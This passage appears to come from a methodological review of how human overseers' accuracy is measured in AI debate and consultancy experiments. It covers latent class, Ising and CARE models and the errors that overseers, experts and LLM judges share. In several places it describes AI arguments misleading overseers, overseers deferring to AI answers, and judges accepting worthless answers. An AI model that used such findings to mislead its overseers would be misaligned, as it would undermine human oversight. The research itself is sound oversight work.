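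In *CROWDLAB*, Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022) compared ways of finding wrong labels in a set of 10,000 images labelled by 511 people. One way was to count an image classifier as an extra annotator and fit the Dawid and Skene model to the enlarged group. They say that this improves performance, but one of their tables shows mixed results. Without a classifier, the 100 labels that the model rated least reliable contained about 13 times as many errors as a random sample would. With the weaker of two classifiers added, the 100 lowest-rated labels contained fewer than 9 times as many. Adding the stronger classifier helped among the 50 lowest-rated labels but not among the 100. Both classifiers were trained on the annotators' own majority votes, so they may have learned some of the annotators' mistakes.

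### How shared errors distort the estimates

In the running example, the overseer is right 80% of the time, the expert 90% and the judge 85%. With independent errors, the overseer and the judge are both wrong on 30 of the 1,000 questions and agree on 71%. Suppose they are both wrong on 80 questions instead, perhaps because the same confident phrasing misleads them. Each is as accurate as before, but they now agree on 81% of questions. The three-rater formula becomes

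(2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.62 / 0.56 = 0.53

which puts the overseer's accuracy at 86%. The judge could also share errors with the expert, for example because it saw a public benchmark's labels, including the wrong ones, during training. The last column below shows what happens if 50 extra shared errors fall there instead.

| | True accuracy | Estimate if the judge shares errors with the overseer | Estimate if the judge shares errors with the expert |
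|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | 80% | 86% | 76% |
| Judge | 85% | 93% | 91% |
| Expert | 90% | 83% | 97% |

The formula overestimates the accuracy of the two raters who share errors and underestimates the accuracy of the third. In the first case, the overseer and the judge both appear more accurate than the expert. The formula would give an impossible estimate there, which would reveal the problem, only if the overseer shared about 140 of the judge's 150 errors.

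A fourth rater can show that something is wrong without showing what. Suppose we use two judges, each right 85% of the time, and they are both wrong on 90 questions. The formula puts the overseer at 80% if we use the expert and either judge, but at 74% if we use both judges and leave out the expert. The mismatch tells us that some raters share errors. However, two explanations produce exactly the same counts for every pattern of four verdicts:

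| | The two judges share errors | The overseer and the expert share errors |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's accuracy | 80% | 74% |
| Expert's accuracy | 90% | 82% |
| Each judge's accuracy | 85% | 94% |

The first column will appeal to readers who distrust language models and the second to those who distrust the experts, and more questions would not settle which column to prefer.

### Ising models

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrow a model from the physics of magnets to describe judges that influence or resemble one another. Let m_j = 1 when judge j accepts an answer and 0 when it rejects it. Among answers whose true status is t (correct or wrong), the probability of a pattern of verdicts is proportional to

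exp(Σ h_j m_j + Σ W_jk m_j m_k)

The first sum runs over judges and the second over pairs of judges. The number h_j sets how readily judge j accepts answers of that status. The coupling W_jk is positive if judges j and k tend to accept together and negative if they tend not to. If every coupling is zero, the judges are conditionally independent.

One version of the model uses the same couplings between judges for correct and wrong answers. The couplings then cancel when we compare the two possibilities, so the best rule for deciding whether an answer is correct is a weighted vote, with weights that allow for the dependence between judges. The other version lets the couplings differ, so agreement between a particular pair of judges can itself be evidence about whether the answer is correct.

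Ignoring the couplings can reverse the conclusion. In one of Balasubramanian and colleagues' examples, judges 1 and 3 usually vote together, but judge 1 rejects one answer that judges 2 and 3 accept. This pattern is 25 times as common for wrong answers as for correct ones, so if half of all answers are correct, an answer with this pattern has a 3.8% chance of being correct. A calculation that uses the judges' true individual error rates but assumes their errors are independent gives 96.8%. The example is extreme, because judges 1 and 3 accept wrong answers much more often than correct ones and the pattern occurs only about once in 400 answers.

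Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that adding judges does not always solve the problem, even if each judge does better than chance. Suppose half of the answers are correct. For 80% of these, most judges accept the answer, but for the other 20% they err together and most reject it. A vote that assumes the judges err independently will then be wrong on about 10% of all answers, however many judges take part. A rule that uses the dependence can bring the error close to zero in their setting, because the judges there agree more closely on correct answers than on wrong ones, even when they agree in rejecting a correct answer. Real judges may not show this pattern.

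In tests with six language models, the Ising models recovered more of the datasets' labels than voting did:

| | Relevance of a passage | Toxicity of a comment | Accuracy of a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 80% | 69% | 60% |
| Weighted vote assuming independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
| Ising, same couplings | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Ising, different couplings | 90% | 79% | 68% |

The method achieved these substantial gains without using any labels. But the table shows how well each method recovers labels, while an oversight study needs the error rates of particular raters, and the estimates of those rates might still be wrong.

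The method also needs more raters than most oversight studies have. If the couplings are the same for correct and wrong answers, four raters provide 15 frequencies for 15 unknowns. If the couplings differ, five raters are needed to provide as many frequencies as unknowns. Even then the data may not determine the answer. Couplings alone can reproduce how often each pair of raters agrees, so only patterns among three or more raters can separate the effect of the truth from that of the couplings. Both columns of the four-rater table above are special cases of the version with the same couplings, so fitting that version can't distinguish between them. Balasubramanian and colleagues leave open when their fitting procedure finds the right parameters.

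### Separating quality from shared biases

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models the source of the judges' shared errors directly. In the model, a judge's score depends on the answer's true quality and on hidden confounders, such as length or style, that affect several judges at once.

CARE-SVD is for numerical scores. It starts by inverting the covariance matrix of the judges' scores. The inverse shows how closely two judges' scores are related after accounting for the other judges. CARE-SVD splits this inverse into a sparse part, which represents direct links between a few pairs of judges, and a part explained by a small number of hidden factors. It then treats the strongest factor as quality.

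CARE-Tensor extends the three-rater idea. With one yes-or-no quality and one yes-or-no confounder, there are four hidden classes instead of two, such as "good and long" or "bad and long". The method sorts the judges into three groups and infers the classes from how the groups' verdicts vary together. The groups' verdicts must be independent once both quality and the confounder are fixed. This is weaker than ordinary conditional independence because a bias such as a preference for long answers no longer violates it.

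Zhao and colleagues tested both versions with 11 to 20 small language models as judges. On six datasets with numerical scores, CARE-SVD had the smallest errors every time, up to 26.8% smaller than those of a majority vote. On six datasets with two possible labels, the accuracies were:

| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid and Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
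| CivilComments | 69.1% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU-BETTER | 70.1% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU-SAFER | 69.8% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 60.0% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

The Dawid and Skene model did better than a majority vote on three datasets but about 15 points worse on the two PKU datasets. We would expect this drop if the model's latent class had captured a bias that the judges share, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. CARE-Tensor beat both methods on all six datasets, while CARE-SVD did worse than a majority vote on three.

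Another test used six types of worthless answer, such as a lone semicolon or the words "Thought process:". A majority vote of the judges accepted between 44% and 67% of them, depending on the type. CARE-Tensor rejected every answer of two types but accepted between 37% and 50% of the other four. Separating out a confounder therefore helps against such answers, but the false acceptance rate on those four types would be unacceptable in an answer key.

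CARE's weak point is identifying which hidden factor is quality. Zhao and colleagues assume that quality causes the strongest variation the judges share. In the earlier example of raters swayed by an authoritative tone, tone would be the strongest shared factor, and CARE would treat it as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the right factor when the assumption is doubtful. In an oversight study, those ratings would have to be more trustworthy than the key, or the expert's misconceptions could determine which factor counts as quality.

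### Bounds that allow any dependence

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) shows that we can learn nothing about prevalence from a panel of language models if we assume nothing about how their errors are related and make no other assumptions.

The proof takes one line. Let P(u) be how often a pattern of verdicts u occurs. It is a mixture of how often the pattern occurs among correct answers and among wrong ones:

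P(u) = π × P(u | T = 1) + (1 − π) × P(u | T = 0)

If the pattern is equally common in both groups, this equation holds for every value of π from 0 to 1. The judges' agreement might then come entirely from something unrelated to whether the answers are correct. Adding more judges doesn't help. Assuming that correct answers receive at least as many acceptances as wrong ones doesn't help either, because both groups could still receive each pattern of verdicts equally often.

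Outside evidence about even one judge changes this. Suppose we know that a judge's sensitivity is at least a and its specificity at least b, and that it accepts a share p of the answers. It accepts at least a × π of all answers, because it accepts at least that many correct ones, so π can't exceed p / a. Applying the same argument to rejections gives the lower limit:

(p + b − 1) / b ≤ π ≤ p / a

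Chen and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 chatbot responses, of which experts had judged 65% toxic. GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of the responses, with a sensitivity of 79.5% and a specificity of 87.1%. The bounds on the toxic share are therefore 0.433 / 0.871 = 49.7% and 0.562 / 0.795 = 70.7%. If we treated the two rates as exact rather than as minimums, the Rogan-Gladen formula would give 65%. That single estimate depends on the rates being the same in the new data, whereas the interval also allows for a judge that does better there than in the calibration sample.

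Adding two more models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2, did not narrow the interval. Each model's own interval contained GPT-4's, and a calculation that used every combination of the three models' verdicts gave the same limits as GPT-4 alone. When Chen and colleagues replaced the measured error rates with cautious lower confidence limits, the interval widened to 46.8%–74.4%.

The interval also depends on whether researchers record which judge gave which verdict. With only the number of positive votes per response, it would have been 34.8% to 73.1%. For another 28,194 responses, the dataset contained only vote counts, and the upper limit was 100%.

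An argument similar to Chen and colleagues' can bound an overseer's accuracy, though they don't derive such a bound. The overseer's accuracy can differ from its rate of agreement with another rater by at most that rater's error rate, because agreeing with the rater differs from being correct only on questions the rater gets wrong. In the first correlated example above, the overseer agrees with the expert on 74% of questions. If we know that the expert is wrong on 10%, the overseer's accuracy must be between 64% and 84%. The judge agrees with the overseer on 81% and is wrong on 15%, which gives a range of 66% to 96%. Together, these ranges limit the overseer's accuracy to between 66% and 84%. This is a wide range, but it contains the true 80% and excludes the latent class model's estimate of 86%. Calculating it requires evidence about both raters' accuracy, which could come from a sample of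 verified labels.

### Panels of people and models

Carro and colleagues also tested groups of overseers. In their debates, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another argued for a false one on each of 100 scientific and technical subtopics. The five experiments had 507 participants in total, each of whom took part in one session.

To study voting, Carro and colleagues took people who had read the same debate and afterwards put them into 72 groups of three. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's stated confidence raised the post-debate figure to 65.3%. Across the three conditions these people came from, individuals were right about 59% of the time after a debate. If their errors were independent, a majority of three such people would be right 63% of the time, almost exactly the 62.5% observed.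 But with 72 groups the margin of error is about 11 points, so the result is also compatible with many shared errors.

Discussion made little difference to accuracy. People who talked the debate over with one another were right 63.0% of the time beforehand and 62.2% afterward. In another condition, each person talked with two language models, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance. Each model argued for a side the experimenters had assigned, so the models acted more like extra debaters than extra raters. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the models' own verdicts would have added.

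For the all-model panels, Carro and colleagues told some judges to hold a true belief about the general topic and others a false one, with one side ahead by a single judge. After debates, panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 voted correctly 53.8% of the time and panels of seven 56.3%, a difference well within chance. The scores are near 50% largely because half of the panels began with a mistaken majority. In this experiment, adding copies of the model did not overcome an error that most of them shared.

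Without these instructions, five commercial models were right between 79% and 96% of the time after reading a debate, compared with 57.6% for people judging alone. Carro and colleagues think the models probably knew many of the facts from their training data. Such a judge could be a very informative third rater in a study of human overseers. It might also help find errors in the answer key, because the researchers wrote the statements themselves and no domain experts checked them. But Carro and colleagues combined verdicts by voting and discussion, and did not use the agreement between people and models to estimate anyone's error rates.

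Their results also suggest that researchers should use the verdicts judges give before any discussion. When panels of three Claude copies had to reach a consensus, judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time and judges in the majority only 5%. A latent class model would treat the resulting agreement as evidence of accuracy.

### Choosing the judges

A less accurate judge can be more useful if its errors are independent of the other raters' errors. Suppose the third rater in the running example is right only 75% of the time but shares no errors beyond chance with the others. The formula then correctly estimates the overseer's accuracy at 80%, with a margin of error of about 3.6 points for 1,000 questions. The more accurate judge, which is right 85% of the time but shares 80 errors with the overseer, gives an estimate that is 6 points too high however many questions we use.

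An obvious way to reduce shared errors is to use judges from different model families. Carro and colleagues' results offer some indirect support. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in seven-member panels drawn from five models, but slightly lowered it in panels made up of one model. The members of the mixed panels also played people with different backgrounds, so the benefit may not have come from mixing models. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in mixed panels, which would have been closer to what a latent class model requires. Chen and colleagues warn that even models from different developers may share training text, benchmarks and synthetic data. Asking the same model several times is worse, because it can repeat the same systematic error each time.

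The judge should also come from a different family than the AI whose answers it assesses. Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that language models overrate answers from their own family and tend to prefer the second of two answers. Human overseers may be affected by order too, so researchers should shuffle the answers separately for the overseer and each judge. Otherwise, a shared preference for the second answer would cause shared errors.

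Giving the judges different information may do more than changing the model. One judge could check an answer against the source text, and another could answer the question without seeing the AI's answer. For programming problems, a set of tests could serve as a rater instead of a language model. Researchers who know what each judge has read can predict which judges will share errors, as Asselineau and colleagues did for the campylobacter tests, and can include a dependence term for those judges.

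## When experts and overseers read the same AI arguments

Human raters, like language models, can share mistakes because they have read the same text. Suppose the overseer and the expert behind the answer key both read a debate in which a debater convincingly misquotes a source. If both believe the misquotation, they make the same mistake, and the overseer gains a point for it. This inflates the score in a similar way to incorporation bias, but differs from it because the overseer's verdict plays no part in the key.

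### The covariance term

Let a be the overseer's accuracy and e the expert's. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on a share (1 − a)(1 − e) of the questions. Let c be the amount by which the true share exceeds this, which is the covariance of their errors. With a and e fixed, each extra question that both get wrong also means one more that both get right, so c counts twice:

agreement = ae + (1 − a)(1 − e) + 2c

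In the running example, the overseer is right on 80% of 1,000 questions and the expert on 90%. The expert makes 100 errors, so the two can share between 0 and 100 errors. The covariance therefore lies between −0.02 and 0.08, and the two can agree on 70% to 90% of the questions.

| Questions both get wrong | Agreement with the key | Score after the Staquet correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 75% |
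| 20 (independent errors) | 74% | 80% |
| 50 | 80% | 87.5% |
| 100 | 90% | 100% |

The overseer's true accuracy is 80% in every row. In the last row, the raw score is 10 points too high and the correction makes it 20 points too high. The corrected score is further from the true accuracy than the raw score once the two raters share more than about 33 errors, only 13 more than we would expect by chance. If researchers knew c, they could subtract 2c from the agreement before applying the formula, but they can't work out c from the two sets of labels.

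Unlike independent errors in the key, shared errors can also make two equally accurate protocols score differently. Suppose overseers answer 80% of 1,000 two-choice questions correctly after both debates and consultancies, and the expert, who has read only the debates, gets 100 wrong. If overseer and expert share 60 errors after debates and 20 after consultancies, debate scores 82% and consultancy 74%.

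A simple model shows how arguments give rise to c. Suppose a share m of the questions come with a persuasive false argument, and the two raters err independently once we know whether a question is one of these. Then

c = m(1 − m) × (rise in the overseer's error rate) × (rise in the expert's error rate)

where each rise is the error rate on questions with such an argument minus the error rate on the rest. Let 100 of the 1,000 questions have one. The overseer falls for 80 of these arguments and errs on 120 of the other 900 questions, while the expert falls for 50 and errs on 50 of the others. This gives c = 0.027 and about 47 shared errors. Agreement is 79%, and the corrected score is 87%.

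Because the two rises are multiplied, c is zero if either rater is unaffected by the arguments. We therefore need evidence that AI arguments mislead experts as well as overseers. Difficult questions can produce a covariance in the same way, even if nobody reads an argument.

### Evidence that overseers follow the AI

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts from Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment. On the MMLU exam questions, participants sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages before correct answers and 5.6 before wrong ones. They did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the assistant when they didn't.

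Deferring to the assistant could explain the participants' entire gain, from 57% alone to 75% with its help. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest would also score 57%. If this person accepted the assistant's answers instead of guessing, and the assistant's 66% accuracy held on those questions, the score would rise to about 80%. Deference need not be the explanation, since people may simply have asked more about harder questions. On the QuALITY stories, which participants had no time to read, conversation length had no clear relationship with accuracy.

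Deference works only while people know things the AI doesn't. An overseer who defers also accepts every wrong answer the AI gives on unfamiliar questions, so their specificity on those questions is zero.

In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-option questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants first stated how likely each option was to be correct. They then read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI tools. Half of them also got suggestions from GPT-4 on what to look up.

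Participants were right 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without them. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so people could have done as well by accepting every answer and skipping the research. On average, their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after the research, even when the answer was wrong, though it rose more when the answer was right. Many treated a failure to find contradicting evidence as support for the answer. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided."

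Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias. But no group researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answer, so some of the increase may have come from misleading material online that would also have persuaded people who hadn't seen that answer. Domain experts thought that only 39% of GPT-4's suggestions for the 12 questions it got wrong would lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

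The experiment is good evidence that overseers make many of the same mistakes as the AI, but much weaker evidence about whether experts do. Experts helped to prepare the questions and verified the answers, but nobody tested whether GPT-4's explanations would have misled an expert who didn't yet know the answer. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the bias may be weaker when the evaluators are experts.

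AI probably influences experts too, though. The expert annotators in Choi and colleagues' study agreed with a language model far more often when they could see its suggestions. Trust in AI may matter as well as knowledge. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that annotators with a more favourable view of AI left more of its errors uncorrected, even though the task was objective.

### Checking a critique or taking it on trust

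An overseer who checks an argument should be harder to mislead than one who merely weighs how convincing it sounds. Elasky and colleagues examined this in their experiments on programming and logic problems. They had a language model review transcripts and record whether the overseer had done its own work, such as tracing the code, or had only summarised what the proposer and critic said. These are the rates among the overseer's correct verdicts:

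| Overseer | Checked without a critic | Checked with a critic | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B (programming) | 99% | 98% | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 88% | 91% | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (logic) | 100% | 100% | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-20B (programming) | 82% | 31% | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3-4B (programming) | 67% | 53% | −0.2 points |

The last column shows the gain in macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for correct and wrong solutions. Debate helped the three overseers that kept checking but had no measurable effect on the two that checked less once a critic appeared. But in those two pairings the critic was also no better than the overseer at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so we can't tell from five pairings how much the checking itself contributed. Also, no person verified the reviewing model's classifications.

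In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a case of each kind. In one, a program was supposed to reject impossible requests but let some through. The critic gave the correct lower limit, and the overseer rederived it, traced a small input by hand and changed its verdict. In the other, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when the input was zero. The overseer accepted the program anyway, replying that it treated zero as a special case, although the code contained no such line.

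Checking should weaken the dependence between overseer and expert, because a check uses evidence from outside the argument. In the simple model above, suppose checking halves the number of false arguments the overseer falls for, from 80 to 40. The overseer's accuracy rises from 80% to 84% and c falls from 0.027 to 0.011, but the raw score stays at 79%. The expert is right on only half of those 100 questions, so an overseer who gets more of them right doesn't agree with the expert more often. If the expert fell for more than half, the better overseer would get a lower score.

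Still, some dependence may remain. In the three successful pairings, the overseers' scores were within 3 points of the critic's, and Elasky and colleagues conclude that the overseers were largely adopting the critic's judgement. An expert who relied on the same critic would probably miss many of the same faults. In at least 89% of the overseers' remaining false acceptances on the logic problems, the overseer adopted the rule that the proposer claimed to have found and checked the solution against it, without testing the rule itself. An expert could easily do the same.

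So the claim that checking weakens dependence has so far been argued but not shown empirically. Elasky and colleagues scored their overseers against hidden tests and exact solutions, so their results contain no expert errors to compare with the overseers'.

### Fixed-effect and log-linear models

If researchers know which raters share errors, they can add the covariance to a latent class model. A fixed-effect model does this directly. For correct AI answers, it replaces the product of the overseer's and expert's probabilities with

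P(V = v, K = k | T = 1) = P(v | T = 1) × P(k | T = 1) ± c₁

The sign is plus when the verdicts match and minus when they differ. Wrong answers have their own covariance, c₀, and the c in the agreement formula is the average of c₁ and c₀, weighted by prevalence. Because no probability can be negative, c₁ can't exceed the smaller sensitivity minus the product of the two sensitivities. In the running example that limit is 0.8 − 0.72 = 0.08, as before.

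Keeping the two covariances separate is useful. An AI that only defends its own answer misleads readers mainly when that answer is wrong, so we expect c₀ to be larger. In a debate with assigned sides, every question has a debater arguing for the wrong answer, so both covariances may be substantial.

When several raters share errors, the limits on the covariances become complicated. Log-linear models avoid this by working with the logarithms of the probabilities. They use the same formula as the Ising models of Balasubramanian and colleagues, and each coupling between two raters is the logarithm of an odds ratio. In the row of the first table with 50 shared errors, the odds that the expert is right are 15 to 1 when the overseer is right and 3 to 1 when the overseer is wrong. The odds ratio is 5, compared with 1 if the errors were independent. Any couplings give valid probabilities, but the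 raters' sensitivities and specificities are no longer separate terms in the model, so researchers have to calculate them by adding up the probabilities of the patterns.

### What happens when a model ignores dependence

Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated studies in which 500 people, half of them infected, each took five tests. One test resembled a bacterial culture, with a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 99%, and its errors were independent of the others'. The other four resembled blood tests, with a typical sensitivity of 65% and specificity of 90%. Depending on the scenario, the blood tests' errors were correlated among infected people, uninfected people, both or neither. Keddie and colleagues generated 1,000 datasets for each scenario and fitted five models to each dataset.

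The model that treated culture as perfect did worst. It underestimated the blood tests' specificity by 10 to 20 points, and its 95% intervals never contained the true value. The model that assumed independence did much better even when the assumption was false. Its intervals contained the blood tests' true specificity about 95% of the time and their true sensitivity at least 80% of the time. Keddie and colleagues conclude that wrongly assuming independence is still much better than wrongly assuming a perfect reference.

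The independence model did fail badly on culture. When the blood tests tended to be wrong about the same infected people, the model's intervals contained culture's true specificity only 8% of the time. This is probably because the model tended to count culture's result as a false positive when culture found an infection that all the blood tests missed. Similarly, an expert who was the only one to see through a false argument would appear to have made a mistake.

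Keddie and colleagues' conclusion may not hold for an expert who has read the debate, because in their simulation the reference test shared no errors with the tests it was used to measure. We can show this by adding an independent language-model judge, right 85% of the time, to the running example. If the overseer and the expert share 50 errors, a latent class model that assumes independence puts the overseer's accuracy at 84%, while the raw score is 80%, which happens to be exactly right. If they share 100, the model gives 89% and the raw score is 90%, so neither method is reliably better.

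The choice of model matters in real data too. Keddie and colleagues reanalysed five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, in 320 patients with fever in Thailand. They estimated one blood test's specificity at 87% with a model that assumed all errors were independent, and at 76% with a better-fitting model that allowed the blood tests to share errors among both infected and uninfected patients.

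### Detecting which raters share errors

Researchers often begin with a model that assumes independence and then look for pairs of raters who agree more often than it predicts. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, tried this approach on simulated data from four tests. Only the first two tests shared errors, and only among diseased people. The researchers varied the tests' accuracy, the prevalence, the strength of the dependence and the number of participants across 504 settings, and simulated 1,000 datasets for each.

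The independence model overestimated the sensitivity of the two dependent tests by a median of 9.4 points, and in the worst settings by about 40. The usual checks mostly pointed to the wrong pair:

| Check | Flagged the dependent pair | Flagged the other two tests |
|---|---|---|
| Residual correlations | 12% | 65% |
| Chi-squared test for each pair | 10% | 50% |

In one setting, for example, all four tests had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, so each pair would have agreed 82% of the time if their errors had been independent. Shared errors raised the first pair's agreement to 87%. The model accounted for this by overestimating the accuracy of those two tests and underestimating that of the other two. It then predicted that the other two would agree only 79% of the time. They actually agreed 82% of the time, so they looked like the pair with shared errors.

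This could easily mislead researchers who use an overseer, an expert and two language-model judges. If the overseer and the expert fell for the same arguments, the checks might well flag the two judges instead, and the researchers would then add a dependence term for the wrong pair.

The checks did identify the dependent pair of tests in some settings, including one where those two tests had a sensitivity and specificity of only 60% and the other two had 90%. An oversight study would resemble this only if both language-model judges were far more accurate than the expert. Small samples are also a problem, because with 500 participants the checks detected that anything was wrong in only 42% to 59% of the datasets.

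Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log-Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, asked how much log-linear models help when researchers do know which tests are dependent. They simulated 36 scenarios, based on real studies of HIV, childhood tuberculosis and the parasitic disease visceral leishmaniasis, and on Keddie and colleagues' simulation. Wherever the independence model was clearly biased, adding the right dependence terms reduced the bias. But the models needed a lot of data. In one tuberculosis scenario with 2,000 people, even fitting the same model that had generated the data overestimated one test's sensitivity by 7 points on average. The bias was much smaller with 5,000 people.

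When researchers don't know which pairs of tests share errors, they can include a dependence term for every pair and use shrinkage priors, which pull small terms toward zero. This gave reasonable estimates when tests shared errors only among diseased people. When tests also shared errors among healthy people, the fit often failed, and with 2,000 people the usual criterion identified only 13% to 15% of the true dependence terms. Debates between assigned sides may be closer to this harder case, and few oversight experiments have thousands of questions with four or five verdicts on each.

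### Experts who label before reading any AI argument

Shared errors are hard to detect or correct afterwards, so researchers should try to prevent them, for example by having the expert label each question before seeing any AI argument. In the formula for c, the rise in the expert's error rate on questions with a persuasive false argument is then zero, provided these questions aren't also harder for other reasons. Even if the overseer falls for every such argument, those errors correctly lower the overseer's score.

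*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) recommends keeping human annotators unaware of other annotations, to make conditional independence more plausible. This isn't strict enough for oversight experiments, because an expert who has seen no verdicts may still have read the debate. Even the AI's answer alone could influence an expert who trusts the AI. It would be safer to give the expert only the question and any source material, record the expert's own answer, and then compare it with the AI's.

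Shared bias among reviewers is a related reason to ask for a new answer instead of approval of an existing one. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that when reviewers check labels one after another and may all have the same bias, a method that treats each approval as independent evidence can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. Further reviews of that label may never reveal the problem, but under some conditions a fresh label can. Five experts who approve an answer after reading the same debate may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

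Withholding the debate may make the expert less accurate. If the expert's accuracy falls from 90% to 85% but the errors become independent of the overseer's, the overseer agrees with the key on 71% of the questions. The Staquet formula then recovers the overseer's true accuracy of 80%, with a margin of error of about 4 points for 1,000 questions. With an expert who has read the debate, the corrected score could fall anywhere between 75% and 100%. The less accurate key is therefore better for estimating the overseer's accuracy, as long as researchers know roughly how accurate the key is.

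As in the two-stage procedure for medical panels, the expert can read the debate after recording a first label, then record a second. If experts often change their labels to match the side the overseer chose, the arguments are influencing both. This doesn't show whether the debate corrected or misled the experts, so researchers should use a more trustworthy procedure to settle at least some of the changed labels. Until then, they should score the overseer against the first label.

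Many debate experiments already meet this standard, perhaps by accident. The labels for the QuALITY stories, for example, existed before Michael and colleagues or Khan and colleagues ran debates about them. The risk will grow as researchers move to questions so hard that experts want to read the AI's reasoning before they choose an answer.

Labels made without AI arguments can still be wrong. Elasky and colleagues found this when they used debates to examine BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks graded by automated tests. One task asked for a value for each day in a range that included both end dates, so 1 to 10 January should have given ten values, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the overseer accepted them, but they failed the test. A review done mainly by language models flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. The Staquet formula can correct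 for errors like these if the overseer doesn't share them.

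## When accuracy varies with the question and the model being judged

An expert who labels every question before reading any AI argument can still share errors with the overseer, because some questions are harder for both of them. In the running example so far, each rater's accuracy has been the same on every question. Medical researchers have known since the 1970s that a test's accuracy depends on which patients take it.

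### The spectrum effect

Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009), in *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, studied tests for *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that infects the stomach. They used biopsies from 106 people with indigestion in Portugal and 102 in Mozambique. The same experienced pathologists looked for the bacterium under a microscope, and a DNA test was the reference standard. The pathologists found 96% of the infections in the Portuguese group but only 66% in the Mozambican group.

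Lunet and colleagues think that the Mozambican infections were lighter and easier to miss. Among infections that both methods found, the pathologists graded 21% as mild in Mozambique and 5% in Portugal. This is good evidence but not proof, because nobody could grade the infections that the pathologists missed. The laboratories in the two countries also prepared the DNA samples differently. If the DNA test missed some Mozambican infections as a result, though, the pathologists' true sensitivity there was even lower.

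Such differences are called spectrum effects. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that many diseases lie on a continuum and tests err most often on patients close to the cut-off. A pregnancy test would appear more accurate in an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, where some women are only a few days pregnant. In their worked example, a test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity and specificity of 97% when researchers compare clear cases from a hospital clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic. In the general population, the figures are 72% and 92%. If 10% of a doctor's patients have the infection, a positive result is right 78% of the time using the first pair of figures and 50% using the second.

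In oversight, an overseer tested on blatant mistakes will look better than one tested on subtle mistakes. A stronger AI probably makes fewer blatant ones, so an overseer's specificity may fall as the AI improves, even if the overseer is just as skilled. This would fit Kenton and colleagues' finding that overseers rejected wrong answers less often when the consultant had chosen them.

Difficulty can vary widely within one set of questions. Vach, Schlueter and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Influence of Patient Factors on Accuracy and Decision-Making*, reanalysed a study in which 61 dental scientists, dentists and students judged whether the enamel had worn through at 49 places on extracted teeth. They estimate that the share of raters who would judge a place correctly ranges from under 20% to over 90%. At a place that only 20% of raters would judge correctly, two raters who don't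 confer will both be wrong 64% of the time.

### How difficulty makes raters share errors

Suppose half of the 1,000 questions in the running example are easy and half are hard, and the overseer and the expert err independently within each half.

| | Overseer right | Expert right | They agree | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 easy questions | 95% | 98% | 93.2% | 0.5 questions |
| 500 hard questions | 65% | 82% | 59.6% | 31.5 questions |
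| All 1,000 | 80% | 90% | 76.4% | 32 questions |

The averages are still 80% and 90%, but the raters now share 32 errors instead of 20 and agree on 76.4% of questions instead of 74%. The correction that assumes independence then gives (0.764 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8 = 83%, which is 3 points too high, even though nobody has read a misleading argument or seen anyone else's verdict.

Adding a language-model judge doesn't solve the problem. If the judge is right on 97% of the easy questions and 73% of the hard ones, its average accuracy is 85%, as before. A latent class model that assumes independence estimates accuracy at 83% for the overseer, 87% for the judge and 90% for the expert. When only two raters share errors, the model underestimates the third rater's accuracy, but here all three are less accurate on the same questions and no estimate is too low. The expert's estimate is almost exactly right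 only because difficulty affects the expert least.

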